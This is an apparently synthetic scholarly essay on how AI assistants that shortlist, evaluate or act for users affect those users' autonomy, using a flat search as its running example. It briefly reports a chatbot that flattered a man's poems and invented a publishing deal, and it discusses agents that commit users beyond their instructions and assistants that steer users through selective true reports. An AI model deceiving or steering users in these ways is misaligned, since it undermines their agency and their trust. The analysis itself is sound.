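# Partial automation of decision stages and its effect on user agency

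## The stages of a decision and what an AI can take over

A person making a decision gathers information, generates options, evaluates them, chooses one and carries out the choice. AI systems can now perform any of these stages. In single-stage help, the system performs one stage and leaves the others, including the choice, to the user. In whole-decision delegation, the user states a goal and the system performs every stage. Many products fall between the two. Keeping the final choice may not be enough to preserve a user's autonomy, though people often assume that it is, and that help with the earlier stages is therefore fairly harmless.

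Renting a flat illustrates all the stages of a decision. A nurse about to start work at a hospital in a city she barely knows gathers information by reading listings, looking up bus routes and asking a future colleague which streets are loud at night. She generates options by working out what she could do, which includes renting a flat within her budget but also a room in a shared house, a three-month sublet, or a place in a cheaper town one train stop out. She evaluates these options by weighing a short commute against a second bedroom, and then she chooses. She carries out the choice by writing to the landlord, haggling over the start date, signing the lease and paying the deposit.

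### Where the stages come from

Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995), in *Opening up Decision Making*, trace the practice of dividing decisions into stages to the philosopher John Dewey in 1910, and credit Herbert Simon with the version that most later research on organisations followed. Simon's 1960 model has three phases. In "intelligence", the decision maker turns confusing signals from the world into a diagnosis of a problem. In "design", they develop possible solutions, and in "choice", they choose one. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, list a fourth phase, review, but do not list carrying out the choice as a phase.

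In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described people with limited knowledge and time who have to search for alternatives. They form an aspiration, meaning an idea of how good an option they ought to find, and take the first option that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. His account replaced the classical economic assumption that a chooser knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and can compare them all on one consistent scale.

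*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a second stage model, from engineering, for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four types of function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Sheridan had earlier helped to draw up a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Further up, the computer lists alternatives, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the top, it acts and ignores the human. The 2000 model lets each type of function have its own level, so a machine might do all of the information acquisition and none of the analysis.

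Neither model lines up exactly with the five stages.

| Stage | In the flat search | Simon | Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading listings, checking bus routes | Intelligence | Information acquisition |
| Generating options | Working out which flats and other arrangements are open to her | Design | No function of its own; split between information analysis and decision selection |
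| Evaluating | Weighing the commute against the space | Between design and choice | Information analysis, running into decision selection |
| Choosing | Settling on one flat | Choice | Decision selection |
| Carrying out | Applying, signing, paying | None | Action implementation |

The engineering model has no separate stage for generating options, perhaps because the operator of a plant or an aircraft mostly knows the possible actions beforehand, whereas someone looking for a flat does not. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) does separate it, dividing decision-making into being well informed, forming the decision space (identifying the options) and choosing, on the grounds that nobody can choose without options to choose from. The five stages take the user's goal as given. Simon's intelligence phase starts earlier, since it includes noticing that there is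 something to decide.

### One flat search, divided five ways

Suppose the nurse asks an assistant only for facts. It collects listings from two rental sites she names and adds the travel time to the hospital. She still works out what her options are, compares them, picks one and deals with the landlord. This is close to the clearest case of help with a single stage. She loses little, except perhaps what she would have noticed while searching herself.

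Now suppose the nurse asks for five flats worth visiting, and the assistant picks them from four hundred listings. She chooses freely among those five, but the other 395 are no longer part of her decision. Neither are the sublet and the town one stop out, if the assistant searched only the city's long-term lets. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues warn that users may mistake a system's output for the whole range of options. Satisficing makes this worse, because if two flats meet her standard and she stops at the first, the order of the list determines where she lives. Her standard can also change. Simon noted that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce, so a poor shortlist could lead her to expect less of the city than it has to offer.

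She might instead find the five flats herself and ask only for help in comparing them. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke describe such a design, called evaluative AI, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* It presents evidence for and against each candidate and recommends none. The assistant would report that one flat is eleven minutes from the hospital and above a bar, and leave her to decide how much each fact matters.

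Comparing options requires deciding what counts as evidence, and "a good place to live" can't be measured directly the way rent and travel time can. Simon met a version of this problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies jointly managed the playgrounds. Their heads seemed to agree on objectives but kept clashing over money. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place for children to play with adult help. Simon concluded that when people cannot tie a goal directly to actions, they judge by substitute goals that they can tie to actions, and that there is no single correct set of substitutes. An assistant that compares flats also needs substitutes. If it gives travel time a lot of weight, a nurse who works night shifts gets a comparison suited to a commuter, though she may most need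 a quiet bedroom to sleep in after work.

With recommendation and approval, the assistant gathers, shortlists and evaluates listings, then names one flat and asks the nurse whether to apply for it. She keeps only the choosing stage, although a single "approve" button can make this look like the lightest arrangement. Holmberg and colleagues class such systems as human-supervised AI. The machine's analysis runs separately from the user's, and she has to reason backwards from an answer to the grounds for it, which can introduce bias. Some designers ask the user to commit to a judgement before she sees the machine's, but Holmberg and colleagues point out that she must still make sense of an analysis in which she had no part. Refusing the recommendation also sends the nurse back to four hundred listings.

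Under whole-decision delegation, the nurse types a budget, a date and the name of the hospital, and an agent (an AI system that can take actions such as sending messages and making payments) searches for flats, picks one and signs for it. She only states the goal, and an agent can take over that too. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) describes a 1998 classification by Michael Lewis that includes "adaptive" agents, which learn from a user's past actions, predict what the user will intend next and act on the prediction. Such an agent could start looking for flats before the nurse had thought of moving.

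An AI can also help without taking over any stage. Holmberg and colleagues give the example of the Reflection Machine, which questions decision makers about their own analysis. With a question such as "would you still want this flat in winter?", the nurse still does every stage herself.

### Autonomy, agency and the sense of agency

Autonomy means governing one's own decisions, which requires both competence and values that are one's own. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues draw on a model that divides competence into four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating what the decision means, and reasoning consistently. Theories of autonomy disagree about what makes a value one's own.

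Agency is a person's actual power to shape what is decided and done. A rough check is whether the result would have been different if the person had wanted something different. Philosophers often use the word for the intention behind an action, as do Subías-Beltrán and colleagues. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. Using a distinction from a review by Miso Kim, An similarly separates the power to make decisions, the capacity for action and the sense of control.

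How much control a user feels can easily differ from how much she has. Suppose the nurse moves the sliders for rent and commute, studies the photographs, rejects two flats and picks a third. She feels entirely in charge. But the rental site puts one management company's flats at the top whatever the slider settings, and all the flats she looked at belong to that company. If she had wanted a different sort of home, she would still have ended up in much the same one. Conversely, a tenant who gives an agent two pages of careful instructions and gets back a signed lease may feel that she had no part in choosing the flat, although different instructions would have led to a different one.

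Autonomy and agency are harder to separate, but it can be done. If a city has only one affordable flat left, the nurse may understand the lease perfectly and know exactly what she values, yet have almost no power over where she lives. Alternatively, she may be able to choose from flats across the city, with an agent that follows her every instruction, but sign without understanding that the lease makes her pay for roof repairs. Or she may want a river view only because an app has been showing her river views for a month. In the last two cases she is shaping the outcome, but it is much less clear that she is governing herself.

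Leaving more stages to the user does not necessarily give them more autonomy. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues regard total control over one's life as unattainable, and aim instead for people to be able to decide when and in what form they give up some autonomy. An cites a feminist account on which a person can exercise autonomy by delegating tasks to someone able to carry out their decision. If the nurse breaks her leg and sends an agent to do the paperwork for a flat she has chosen, she has probably lost no autonomy that matters.

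### Why the stages run together

All of these arrangements depend on being able to tell which stage an assistant is performing. This is often difficult with real assistants, partly because human decisions do not follow the stages either.

Langley and colleagues open with a story about furnishing a new flat. When an aunt who wants to buy a present asks about the colour scheme, Lisa answers "black". Lisa and her father then try every couch and chair in IKEA and like none of them. At last she spots a black stool and imagines it against the white counter, and within an hour they have chosen a table, chairs, cutlery and a rug. "Black" had been little use as a standard until a particular stool made it concrete. Langley and colleagues also argue that it can be hard to say when someone became committed to a decision, and that decisions are tangled up with one another, as the nurse's choice of flat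 would be with her job and with whether her partner moves too. Simon's searcher mixes the stages more plainly, since someone who takes the first acceptable option chooses by stopping the search. The five stages hold up reasonably well as a list of jobs that somebody or something has to do, but they are a poor guide to when each job happens.

Because the stages mix, an AI that supposedly handles only one of them can affect the others. If its shortlist leaves out the flat that would have shown the nurse what she wanted, her evaluation suffers too, even though she still does it herself.

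Search is the most common case. An describes how far an agent might go in helping older adults to "browse and digest" health information. At the lowest level it provides the top search results, at the next it synthesises them on request, and at the highest it also highlights the parts predicted to interest the person. All of these levels are labelled as information support, although top results are already ranked and a synthesis has to leave things out. When the nurse asks what renting near the hospital is like and gets a paragraph on three neighbourhoods, with the most "popular" one first, the assistant has generated options and begun to evaluate them while appearing only to give facts. Email filters also do more than organise incoming information. Lewis classed them among the agents that take over interpretation and evaluation, because they assess which messages are important.

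Holmberg and colleagues think that designers often set out to support a person's analysis and unintentionally end up automating it. That seems plausible for search summaries, where a shorter answer is more convenient and there is no obvious point at which shortening becomes selection.

The last stage, carrying out the choice, has the same problem. Suppose the nurse chooses a flat herself and tells an agent to apply for it. She hasn't said whether to offer the asking rent, how to describe her income, whether to take a twelve-month or a twenty-four-month lease, or what to do about a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent, so the agent has to make these decisions about the tenancy.

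Simon's analysis of employment helps to show when this is acceptable. An employee lets the employer direct her work within what he called a zone of indifference. A secretary, for example, has no great preference for typing one letter over another, so she loses little by leaving that choice to the employer. A user is in the employer's position, but she can likewise accept her agent's choices on matters she is indifferent about. The nurse can let the agent decide when she collects the keys, but she cares about the length of the lease. She has not told the agent where her indifference ends, and she may not know until she reads the clause. The agent would save her little work if it checked every such point with her, but without checking any it could commit her to two years in a flat she meant to try for one.

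## Philosophical arguments about keeping the final choice

Counting the stages of a decision that a user keeps is a poor way to tell whether she still governs it, because some stages matter much more than others. When a nurse is looking for a home, an assistant that only draws up a shortlist can settle most of where she ends up living, while an agent that picks the day she collects her keys takes nothing she would miss. Philosophers offer three other ways to judge whether she remains autonomous. On the first view, she does as long as she makes the final choice. On the second, autonomy lies in the whole process of deciding, so losing an earlier stage can reduce her autonomy more than losing the last one. On the third and most permissive view, she can hand over the entire decision and remain autonomous, provided that she endorses the arrangement on reflection and can end it.

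### Whether the final choice is enough

The simplest argument for the final choice runs like this:

1. A person governs a decision if nobody else can settle it against her will.
2. Whoever makes the final choice can refuse anything that others propose.
3. So nobody else can settle the decision against her will, and she governs it.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein relied on something close to this in defending nudges, which change what people do without changing the options open to them. An employer might enrol all its staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. This forces nobody, but more people will probably end up in the plan than if they had to opt in. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that the form can affect the choice even when everyone has to fill it in, because asking people which option they reject tends to produce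 different results from asking which they accept. The employee makes the final choice in every version, but whoever wrote the form still influences it. Nobody has overridden her will, so the first premise gives no grounds for objecting to the arrangement.

Koralus also warns against seeing such effects everywhere. Researchers have had to work hard to find reliable ones, and some fade as people gain experience. Maier and colleagues argued in 2022 that no evidence for nudging remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. So the wording of a question may have only a weak effect on what people choose, but removing options from view has a much stronger one.

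*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses a hiring manager who uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants for a junior job to the five or six she will interview. She makes the final choice herself, but if the filter is biased, she may have gone against her own commitment to fairness without knowing it. Although she can reject anyone on the shortlist, she can't hire someone whose name she never saw. She has formal authority, the right to decide, without full control over the outcome. Economists have modelled this gap.

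Sometimes people have the final choice but risk too much by rejecting a system's advice. NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, leaves the prescription to the doctor. But Buijsman and colleagues note that doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a person can show every outward sign of choosing while her agency weakens. Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt for a new life when they confront the change as their own, convert when something coerces them into new values, and drift when inertia or procedure carries them along. Someone who accepts the career an AI ranks first may seem to be opting when she is drifting, even if she had plenty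 of options and felt no pressure.

Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them, invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. He took every step himself. Someone who defends leaving the final choice to the user could answer this case by adding a ban on deception. The ban wouldn't cover Ji's other example, because nobody deceives the student in it. She picks computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also unsettling the entry-level jobs it leads to. But it is less clear that she has lost any autonomy, since students were misjudging the job market long before AI.

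None of this makes filtering bad in itself. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* tests assistants against three conditions for autonomous choice, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The person must be able to understand a rationale for her choice, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Danaher thinks a filter can help with the second condition, because too many options can leave people unable to decide, though he admits the evidence for this is mixed. Villiger's *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) adds that searching takes time and effort, so it is rational to stop once the best option found so far is worth more than continuing to search. Choosing from an AI's list can therefore be sensible.

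Villiger also describes how a recommender system can improve its predictions by changing what a viewer likes, as well as by learning it. The viewer watches the suggested films because searching further isn't worth the trouble, and repeated exposure makes her fonder of that kind of film, so the prediction comes true. Making the final choice each time protects her from coercion but not from this slow change in her tastes.

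### Autonomy as a process

The rival argument starts from what self-government requires:

1. Governing a decision takes competence, and values that are one's own.
2. People use both while they gather information, generate options and evaluate them, as well as when they choose.
3. The final choice can draw only on what those earlier stages supply.
4. So losing an earlier stage can damage autonomy more than losing the last one.

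The framework of Subías-Beltrán and colleagues supports the second premise. They match the four abilities that make up competence to their three parts of a decision. Understanding and appreciation belong to being informed, reasoning to forming the decision space, and only expressing a choice to choosing, so three of the four abilities are used before the person chooses. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also describe two ways of surrendering too much of the work that comes before choosing. Some people have to rely on a system or face exclusion, while others trust it too much or grow tired of checking it.

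Buijsman and colleagues count memory, imagination, planning, self-control and emotional regulation among the competence conditions. Their authenticity condition requires that a person's motives and values be her own, free of distortion and illegitimate outside influence. They assess competence and authenticity in one area of life at a time. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided has lost some autonomy in coding, but she may have gained more if she now builds better software with an assistant.

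Buijsman and colleagues' main worry about competence is that AI systems rarely show when they are failing. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist running an MRI scan can see that the patient has stopped holding their breath and pause the scan. An image recogniser that mistakes bright yellow objects for bananas gives no such warning, and may report high confidence. Its users can't tell when to rely on it and when to stop and think, a judgement that Buijsman and colleagues treat as part of competence. Villiger defends choosing from an AI's list on the assumption that users can roughly judge how accurate the system is, but Buijsman and colleagues think they often can't.

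The lack of any warning that an assistant has made a mistake probably matters most in the early stages. A nurse looking for a flat will find out that the assistant got the rent wrong when she rings the landlord, but if it left out a suitable flat, nothing in her later decision will reveal the omission.

The worry about authenticity is that a person's values may change without her noticing. Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt gave what Buijsman and colleagues call static accounts, on which a motive is authentic if the person wholeheartedly endorses it now. On historical accounts, it also matters how she came to have the motive. Buijsman and colleagues prefer historical accounts and propose as a minimum condition that she be able to become aware that her values have changed. Otherwise she can't judge whether the new ones fit who she is.

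They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as evidence. Participants wrote posts about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it, and both the posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the assistant's bias. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed. Vicente and Matute similarly found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it.

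These experiments support only part of the claim. They followed people for one session or one further task, and Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating a long-term build-up. Participants who failed to notice a bias might also have spotted it if prompted to look, in which case they still met the minimum condition. The case for concern rests more on how hard the damage would be to repair. Taking the AI away may restore a lost skill, but someone whose values have changed has to work out which of two competing sets of values is really hers, using judgement that the change may have affected.

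Buijsman and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Warn users when a case looks unlike the system's training data, or when it has probably missed something. NarxCare counts painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, so a second system could flag prescriptions from vets.
- Have people regularly do the task without AI, as pilots and doctors do in refresher training.
- Add "positive friction", meaning interruptions that make users stop and reflect on what they value.
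- Adapt the system to each user's values, so that the user doesn't end up adapting to the system.

They acknowledge that evidence for the warnings, the training and the friction is thin or missing. There is more evidence for their proposal for dividing roles. They recommend giving the person and the AI independent tasks rather than having the person correct an AI that is doing the same job. Attention drifts when errors are rare, and in one study consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans separately, and a patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. This detected more cancers, with less work, than the usual two radiologists.

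The screening trial doesn't quite support single-stage help, in which the AI does one job and the human another. The radiologist read every scan from start to finish without seeing the AI's answer, so her judgement didn't depend on its output. A user who chooses from an AI's shortlist also has a separate task, but her options exclude anything the AI missed. The nurse would come closest to the radiologist's position by searching one neighbourhood herself and then comparing her list with the assistant's.

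### Saving effort for what matters

In 1911 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking. He compared thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and should wait for decisive moments. His argument is nearly the reverse of the concern that, if autonomy lies in the process of deciding, any help might reduce it.

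Danaher turns this into an argument for AI assistants. Mental effort is limited, so thinking about trivial matters leaves less for important ones. It is good to have the time and ability for important thoughts, and AI assistants help by reducing the effort people spend on trivial matters. It would therefore be good to hand more mental work over to them.

In his 2014 book *The Glass Cage*, the writer Nicholas Carr disputes the last step, which assumes that people will spend the saved effort on something important. He argues that relying on machines may instead weaken their ability to think hard. Carr starts from the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they have had to work at it. In one experiment, van Nimwegen and colleagues gave people a river-crossing puzzle, with or without on-screen hints about legal moves. The people with hints were faster at first,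 but those without hints later solved it more efficiently and remembered the solution better eight months later. Studies of pilots and plant operators have looked for similar losses at work.

Danaher accepts that unused skills decline but denies that this is always bad. He hated tracking his spending and did it badly. Now that his bank's software does it, he has stopped trying to keep count in his head and saves more money. Carr's objection holds in general only if the decline spreads well beyond the task or affects an ability so valuable that losing it makes life much worse. Carr argues that it does spread, because people already live among constant distractions. Danaher replies that assistants can also relieve people whose shortage of money or time is using up their attention. He advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill would be widespread,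 and the practical benefits are small.

Working out what one wants seems to be a good example of the kind of ability Danaher has in mind. People use it to choose jobs, homes and friends, so a decline would be hard to confine to one part of life. Many people also care about doing it themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that participants valued the experience of taking part in activities, apart from whether they trusted the system or gained money. Whitehead's argument depends on someone sorting trivial matters from important ones, and a person who hands over that sorting has no way of knowing which moments are decisive.

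### Hard choices and the person's own reasons

Evaluation may differ from the other stages in a more basic way, because some of its questions may not have answers yet. Which flats are within fifteen minutes of the hospital is settled before the nurse asks, but when she asks which of two very different lives would be better for her, there may not yet be an answer to find.

Villiger develops this point from the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. In an easy choice, one option is better or the two are equally good. Chang argues that in some hard choices the options are "on a par", which means they have roughly similar value but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician, which represents helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which represents pursuing truth. If the two careers were exactly equal,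 a small pay rise for physicians would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

According to Chang, the person can then drift into one option or commit to it. Committing means putting her will behind some feature of the option, such as becoming someone who takes responsibility for others' health, and so giving herself a reason she did not have before. An assistant that tells her medicine is better for her has announced a result when she still had something to decide, which is different from doing the same job more quickly.

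Villiger thinks a person would lose authorship of her career choice if she simply asked ChatGPT which career to pick and did as it said, but not if she found a consideration in its text, recognised it as a reason and made it her own. Porsdam Mann and colleagues similarly argue that when doctors and patients reason with a language model, what matters is that they reflect on a reason, wherever it came from. This argument is convincing, but it is less reassuring if the assistant favours one of several defensible options. Suppose it offers five good reasons for medicine and one for philosophy. Someone choosing between them may reflect carefully on all six and still choose the option the assistant favoured.

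AI systems may also fail to detect that a choice is hard. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, as would someone who had always preferred it, while someone who drifts between the two will look indifferent. A system that learns from behaviour will therefore tend to infer a ranking or a tie and treat the decision as easy. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag likely cases of parity, such as those where the values at stake differ in kind and neither dominates.

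Much of this depends on whether parity exists. Villiger lists other explanations of hard choices, including vagueness, values that can't be compared, and ignorance. If a choice is hard only because the person lacks some fact, a well-informed assistant could supply it, and outsourcing the evaluation would be much like outsourcing a search. But some missing knowledge would be harder to supply. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know what being a parent is like, or how it will change what they value, before becoming one. Villiger doubts that an AI could provide this knowledge, because the data it would need do not seem to exist.

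Koralus's broader claim, which doesn't depend on parity, is that people partly discover their values by making decisions. The nurse may learn how much she cares about quiet only when she has to give up a balcony for it. If so, help with evaluation can deprive her of that discovery even when the recommendation is good, although the loss must be tiny for most everyday purchases.

### Handing over the whole decision

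The argument for delegation accepts that process matters, but lets a person choose her process:

1. A decision is a person's own if she endorses, on reflection, the way it comes about.
2. She can reflectively endorse letting someone else decide.
3. If she can end the arrangement, the other party's power continues to depend on her will.
4. So whole-decision delegation can be autonomous.

The first two premises draw on Dworkin and Frankfurt, who distinguish ordinary preferences from higher-order preferences about which of them to act on. The nurse might feel an urge to check listings until two in the morning and wish she didn't act on it. Giving the search to an agent would then bring her conduct closer to what she wants on reflection.

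Recent proposals for AI agents include both endorsement and revocation. *Self++* (2026) describes a design in which the user sets an outcome and constraints, the AI proposes a plan, and the two revise it until the user endorses it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes revocation part of the definition of delegation, so an agent counts as delegated only while someone retains authority over it. Under this definition, an agent whose owner can no longer override it is autonomous, even if the owner wrote its goals.

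However, ending an arrangement doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it has signed a two-year lease, the nurse is still bound by the lease after dismissing the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that permission be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, with a separate confirmation for irreversible payments and legally binding submissions. That seems right, but it returns the final choice to the user where the stakes are highest, so she no longer delegates the whole decision.

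Endorsement explains how delegation could be autonomous but does not explain when it is wise. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had claimed that nothing could, because authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024) re-examines this dispute in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. On Raz's view, as Owens emphasises in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, authority moves a decision from one person to another. Two conditions can justify the move. The "normal justification thesis" requires that a person would act better on the reasons she already has by following the authority than by following her own judgement. The "independence condition" requires that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for herself. The authority's instruction then replaces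 her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The board knows more about running a marina than most members do. A member who doesn't care about inflatables loses nothing by letting the board decide, but a member for whom the decision was an important exercise of autonomy might lose something. By the same test, the nurse could reasonably let an agent choose her electricity supplier. Her home is a harder case, since she may care about choosing it herself as well as about getting a good one.

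Raz's account fits AI only by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authority, such as a doctor's diagnosis, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to act. An assistant that compares flats has at most theoretical authority. An agent that signs leases comes closer to having practical authority, but its user has no duty to obey it.

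The conditions are also difficult to apply. Placani argues that a person may be unable to compare the value of acting on the right reasons with the value of deciding for herself, and so can't know whether the independence condition holds. The person must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority deserves to be followed, which is hard when a system shows no sign of failing. When two careers are on a par, neither is better, so an agent that picks one can't help her conform better to her existing reasons. The normal justification thesis then gives her no grounds to defer, except perhaps to spare herself the agony of choosing.

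Some critics reject Raz's reconciliation. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) argues that his kind of authority conflicts with a plausible conception of autonomy and rationality. *Against Deference to Authority* (2023) proposes that people obey the state out of habit but break the habit when they have reason to, which would probably work better than letting the state's commands shut out their own reasons. This model is also appealing for using an agent, but it only works if the user notices when to step in.

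The first premise is probably the weakest. Koralus warns that people who use decision aids everywhere may absorb the criteria those aids apply, including those for deciding whether to keep using them. The nurse could then endorse her agent sincerely because months with it have taught her to judge flats as it does. Her endorsement would be authentic on a static account of authenticity, but on a historical account that would depend on how she came to hold it. Danaher sees less danger while she still understands why she defers, and more once deferring becomes automatic. An endorsement she gave a year ago therefore counts for little unless she would give it again, which researchers can try to test.

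### People have always relied on advisers

Danaher has an accountant prepare his tax return, and he asks why using software should threaten his autonomy if that doesn't. He adds that people's preferences have never been entirely their own making, because culture has always shaped what they want and which options they see. For centuries, the Church had far more control over ordinary Europeans than any app has now. Anyone who thinks AI is a special threat therefore has to identify something new about who influences people, or how.

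One candidate is that a few profit-seeking companies control the most popular assistants. Danaher answers that this makes it easier to tell who is to blame when something goes wrong, and cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a firm used Facebook data to target voters. Koralus draws nearly the opposite lesson from the scandal. Everyone can see a warning label on a fizzy drink and argue about it, but users have no shared experience to complain about if an assistant steers each of them differently. Both may be right, but Koralus has the stronger argument here, because knowing whom to blame is useful only after somebody has noticed the problem.

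Another candidate is the method. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls it "hypernudging" when systems keep adjusting a person's options in response to her behaviour. Danaher considers this a difference of degree, and thinks it mostly helps systems serve preferences that users already have. He also trusts people to judge whether a choice has made them happy. But if a system has been changing a user's tastes, her satisfaction shows that her choices and tastes now match, and is little evidence of which changed to fit the other.

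Concerns about scale are harder to dismiss. An accountant with mistaken ideas misleads a few dozen clients, who can check the advice with people who use other accountants. Koralus worries that AI systems trained on similar data will give millions of people similar advice, so fewer of them will try something else and discover that it works better. Relying on the same few systems also makes it easier for outsiders to influence many people at once, and companies already sell services that help businesses appear in ChatGPT's answers. A landlord who once had to win over many letting agents might now need to influence only one or two models.

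Danaher wrote in 2018, when assistants mostly made suggestions and people acted on them. Agents that also sign and pay remove a pause in which a client could ask her adviser why. Refusing all such help is also risky. Koralus points out that people lose agency when they face more decisions than they can handle, especially if they compete with others who use AI. A nurse who insists on reading all four hundred listings may lose the flat to someone else's agent.

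## Formal models of who settles the outcome

Economists have modeled a version of this problem in firms, where managers approve plans from their staff that they have had no time to study. These models apply to a user and an AI assistant with few changes. They show how often a user who keeps the final choice actually settles the outcome, and how much an assistant can achieve by selecting the facts and options the user sees.

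### Approving what one cannot judge

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, contrast formal authority with "real authority", which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over the board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that divisions send them.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate choosing a project. With a nurse and an AI assistant choosing a flat, it works like this:

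1. Several flats are available, and at first they look alike. At least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than renting nothing.
2. The nurse looks into the flats, and with probability *E* she learns enough to judge them all. The assistant learns enough with probability *e*.
3. If the nurse has learnt enough, she takes her own favourite, whatever the assistant proposes.
4. If only the assistant has learnt enough, it proposes the flat it favours. She can't tell whether this is the best one for her, but on average it beats having no flat, so she approves it.
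5. If neither has learnt enough, she rents nothing.

The assistant settles the outcome only when it is informed and the nurse isn't, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose *e* = 0.9. If the nurse is busy and *E* is 0.2, the assistant settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of outcomes. If she studies the market until *E* reaches 0.6, the assistant's share falls to 36%. If she looks into nothing, its share is 90%, the same as under whole-decision delegation, where it would take its favourite option whenever it had learnt enough. A user who approves everything unread therefore has no more control than one who delegates the whole decision.

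The right to refuse may still have some value. Aghion and Tirole note that if one option would seriously harm the boss, and the subordinate can prove which one, the boss can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that his proposal is a different option. The nurse could likewise refuse to sign until the assistant produces the gas safety certificate.

How much she loses when the assistant settles the outcome depends on how closely their interests agree. Aghion and Tirole represent this agreement by α, the value to her of the assistant's favourite as a fraction of the value of her own. Leaving aside the effort of checking, she can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α of what her own favourite would give her. If α is 1, she gets 90% when she checks nothing and 96% when *E* is 0.6, so checking is hardly worth the effort. If α is 0.5, she gets 45% without checking and 78% with it.

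The same formula shows why a sensible user checks a good assistant less. A small increase in *E* is worth 1 − α*e* per unit. With α = 0.9, this benefit is 0.55 if the assistant learns enough half the time (*e* = 0.5), but only 0.19 if it learns enough 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9). Randomised trials have measured how far people defer to AI, but the model predicts a good deal of deference even from people who are neither lazy nor gullible.

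This becomes dangerous if the assistant changes. Suppose the nurse has chosen *E* = 0.2 because α is 0.9, which gives her about 85% of the best she could get. The company behind the assistant then starts taking commission from landlords, and α falls to 0.3. She now gets about 42%. She should check more, but she has to notice the change first, and she had stopped looking closely because the assistant was so good.

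Aghion and Tirole also find that bosses approve more without checking when they supervise too many subordinates or when a decision is urgent. Someone who uses assistants for dozens of decisions a week is much like the overloaded boss, and a nurse competing for flats that go within hours also has to decide quickly.

One part of their argument for delegation applies poorly to software. A human subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects, so giving him the formal right to decide can make him try harder. An AI system's effort depends mostly on its training and on how much computing its developer pays for. Giving it the final choice would save the user some checking but probably wouldn't make it more diligent.

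Keeping the final choice can even leave the boss less informed. In the model, the subordinate may already know things that would make her investigation easier, but he gains from sharing them only if her favourite project gives him more than a fraction *e* of what his own favourite would. With *e* = 0.9, a letting company would gain from helping the nurse check her favourite flat only if it valued that flat at more than 90% of its own favourite. Once the boss has given up the right to overrule him, however, the subordinate always gains from her being well informed, because her suggestions are useful when he has found nothing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) raises the corresponding question of whether a robot has an incentive to share the information that a human needs to use its off switch well.

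Some users let an agent act first and reserve the right to stop it. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. In their model, the boss reverses a project only when letting it stand would be worse for her than undoing it. If breaking a lease costs the nurse two months' rent, she will accept any mistake that loses her less than that, even if she discovers it the next day.

### Persuasion with true reports

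In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate gets his way when the boss knows too little. An assistant can also get its way by telling the user something true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how this works with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor must report the full result of any investigation, but he chooses which investigation to run. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted, even though the judge is rational and knows how he designed it.

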